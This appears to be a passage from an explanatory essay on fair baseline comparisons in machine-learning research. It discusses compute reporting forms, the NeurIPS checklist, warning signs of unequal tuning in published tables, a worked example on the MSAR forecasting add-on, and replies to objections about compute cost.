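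In 2026, the computer-vision conference CVPR made a compute reporting form mandatory as a pilot. Reviewers don't see the forms, and the answers don't affect acceptance. According to a copy of the form in the supplement to a workshop paper by Lundqvist (2026), authors with several baselines should report the compute for the strongest one. The forms show the organisers how much compute the field uses, but they can't help a reviewer notice that the other baselines had no hyperparameter search.

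Authors can also answer the NeurIPS checklist honestly without changing their paper. They may answer "no" if they justify it, and NeurIPS accepts that error bars would take too much compute as a reason. This policy is sensible for a conference that accepts work from small groups. A paper without error bars should then make a weaker claim, but the checklist leaves that to the authors and reviewers.

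For forecasting, Moretti and colleagues propose a model card, a short form that authors fill in for each model. It has fields for input window size, how the model shares weights between series, data scaling, any extra variables such as calendar information, and how computing time grows with the length and number of series. These fields would have exposed the differences in Moretti and colleagues' own experiments. The card describes the model but not the tuning search, so it has no fields for ranges, trials, epochs or stopping. A forecasting paper needs both the card and the list above.

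They also say that authors should not compare new results with copied published scores unless the evaluation set-up is identical, for example because an independent benchmarking platform ran all the models.

### Signs in a published table

A reader usually has only the paper and perhaps its code. Several signs are visible without rerunning anything, and each suggests a question to put to the appendix:

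| Sign | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Baseline scores match an earlier paper to the last digit | The authors copied them, perhaps from a different protocol |
| Baselines use familiar defaults, such as 512 tokens, 96 time steps or 3 epochs | Nobody tuned these settings for the new task |
| The paper gives a search range only for its own model | Search effort was unequal |
| A baseline's best epoch is at or near the cap | The baseline was still improving |
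| The proposed model has an extra training stage | Part of the gain may come from longer training |
| Leads appear only in the last digit, with no spread over seeds | The difference may be noise |
| No trivial method is in the table | All the listed models may be weak |

A warning sign is a reason to look further, not proof of an unfair comparison. *MSAR* (2026) has both good practice and warning signs in the same table. It proposes an add-on that first forecasts a coarse version of the future and then fills in the detail. The main experiment runs five forecasting models on ten datasets with and without the add-on. Every model has a look-back window of 336 steps and uses the same hyperparameters with and without the add-on. A second experiment gives all the models the same search range.

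In the main table, the add-on lowers the average squared error in 41 of the 50 pairs, raises it in eight and leaves one unchanged. Twelve of the 41 improvements are 0.002 or smaller. These twelve are weak evidence of a gain, because the scores are point estimates and the MSAR team acknowledges that it did not study the variation between seeds. The add-on's second training stage also makes training take about 1.67 times as long. The plain models' best epochs would indicate whether they could have benefited from that extra time, and a matched control would settle the question.

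The largest improvement is DLinear's on Exchange, where the error falls from 0.524 to 0.372. Exchange is the currency dataset on which repeating the last known value beat a linear regression, but the table doesn't include that forecast. The consistent improvements on the electricity-transformer datasets are better evidence for the method. On ETTh2, for example, all five models improve, by 0.006 to 0.056.

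### Objections and replies

The most common objection to a fair comparison is the compute it takes. Each extra baseline in the example above adds 85 runs, and reviewers tend to ask for more baselines. But much of that compute depends on how broad the claim is. With 75 runs, a team can make a sound comparison with two baselines on one dataset. A table with ten untuned baselines on seven datasets may take about as many runs and support no conclusion about the design. The team has also usually spent many runs developing its own model, and could move part of that budget to the baselines.

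Equal tuning need not favour rich labs, because a small lab can limit the search for its own model to what it can run for the others. If every model gets ten trials, the lab can claim a result for a budget of ten trials. It can also publish its logs so that someone with more computing can extend the search instead of starting again. Most universities still cannot test whether a new optimizer beats a well-tuned AdamW at the largest scale, and a lab that tests small models can only claim a result for small models.

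Researchers also object that they can't tune an unfamiliar baseline as well as its inventors could. This is a real difficulty, and software can make it worse. HuggingBench reported a Recall@10 of 0.0004 for the recommender KGIN with one of its graphs, no better than a random ranking. Podstawski traced this to a rewritten version of KGIN in the benchmark's software, which left the model's embeddings untrained when run on a GPU, a fault that tuning could not have fixed. The original developers' code scored 0.1169 on the same graph.

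Before tuning a baseline, a team can check its setup by using the original code to reproduce one published score on the original dataset. It should treat a score near chance as a bug until it finds another explanation. It can also email the baseline's developers for advice. An expert would probably still find better settings, so the paper should include the search ranges. The developers can then show where the search fell short, which they couldn't do from a final score alone.

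The details of a matched comparison matter even though whole-model contests have driven progress, because a contest identifies a good system but does not show which part of it to reuse. Moretti and colleagues acknowledge the success of contests such as the ImageNet benchmark and the M competitions in forecasting. To test what a contest leaves out, they replaced the layer that compares channels in iTransformer with a simple feedforward one. The error was practically unchanged on Electricity and Weather, slightly lower on Traffic (0.390 against 0.393) and clearly lower on Solar (0.194 against 0.208). On these four datasets, someone who copied the original layer because iTransformer had done well in a contest would have added computation without reducing error.
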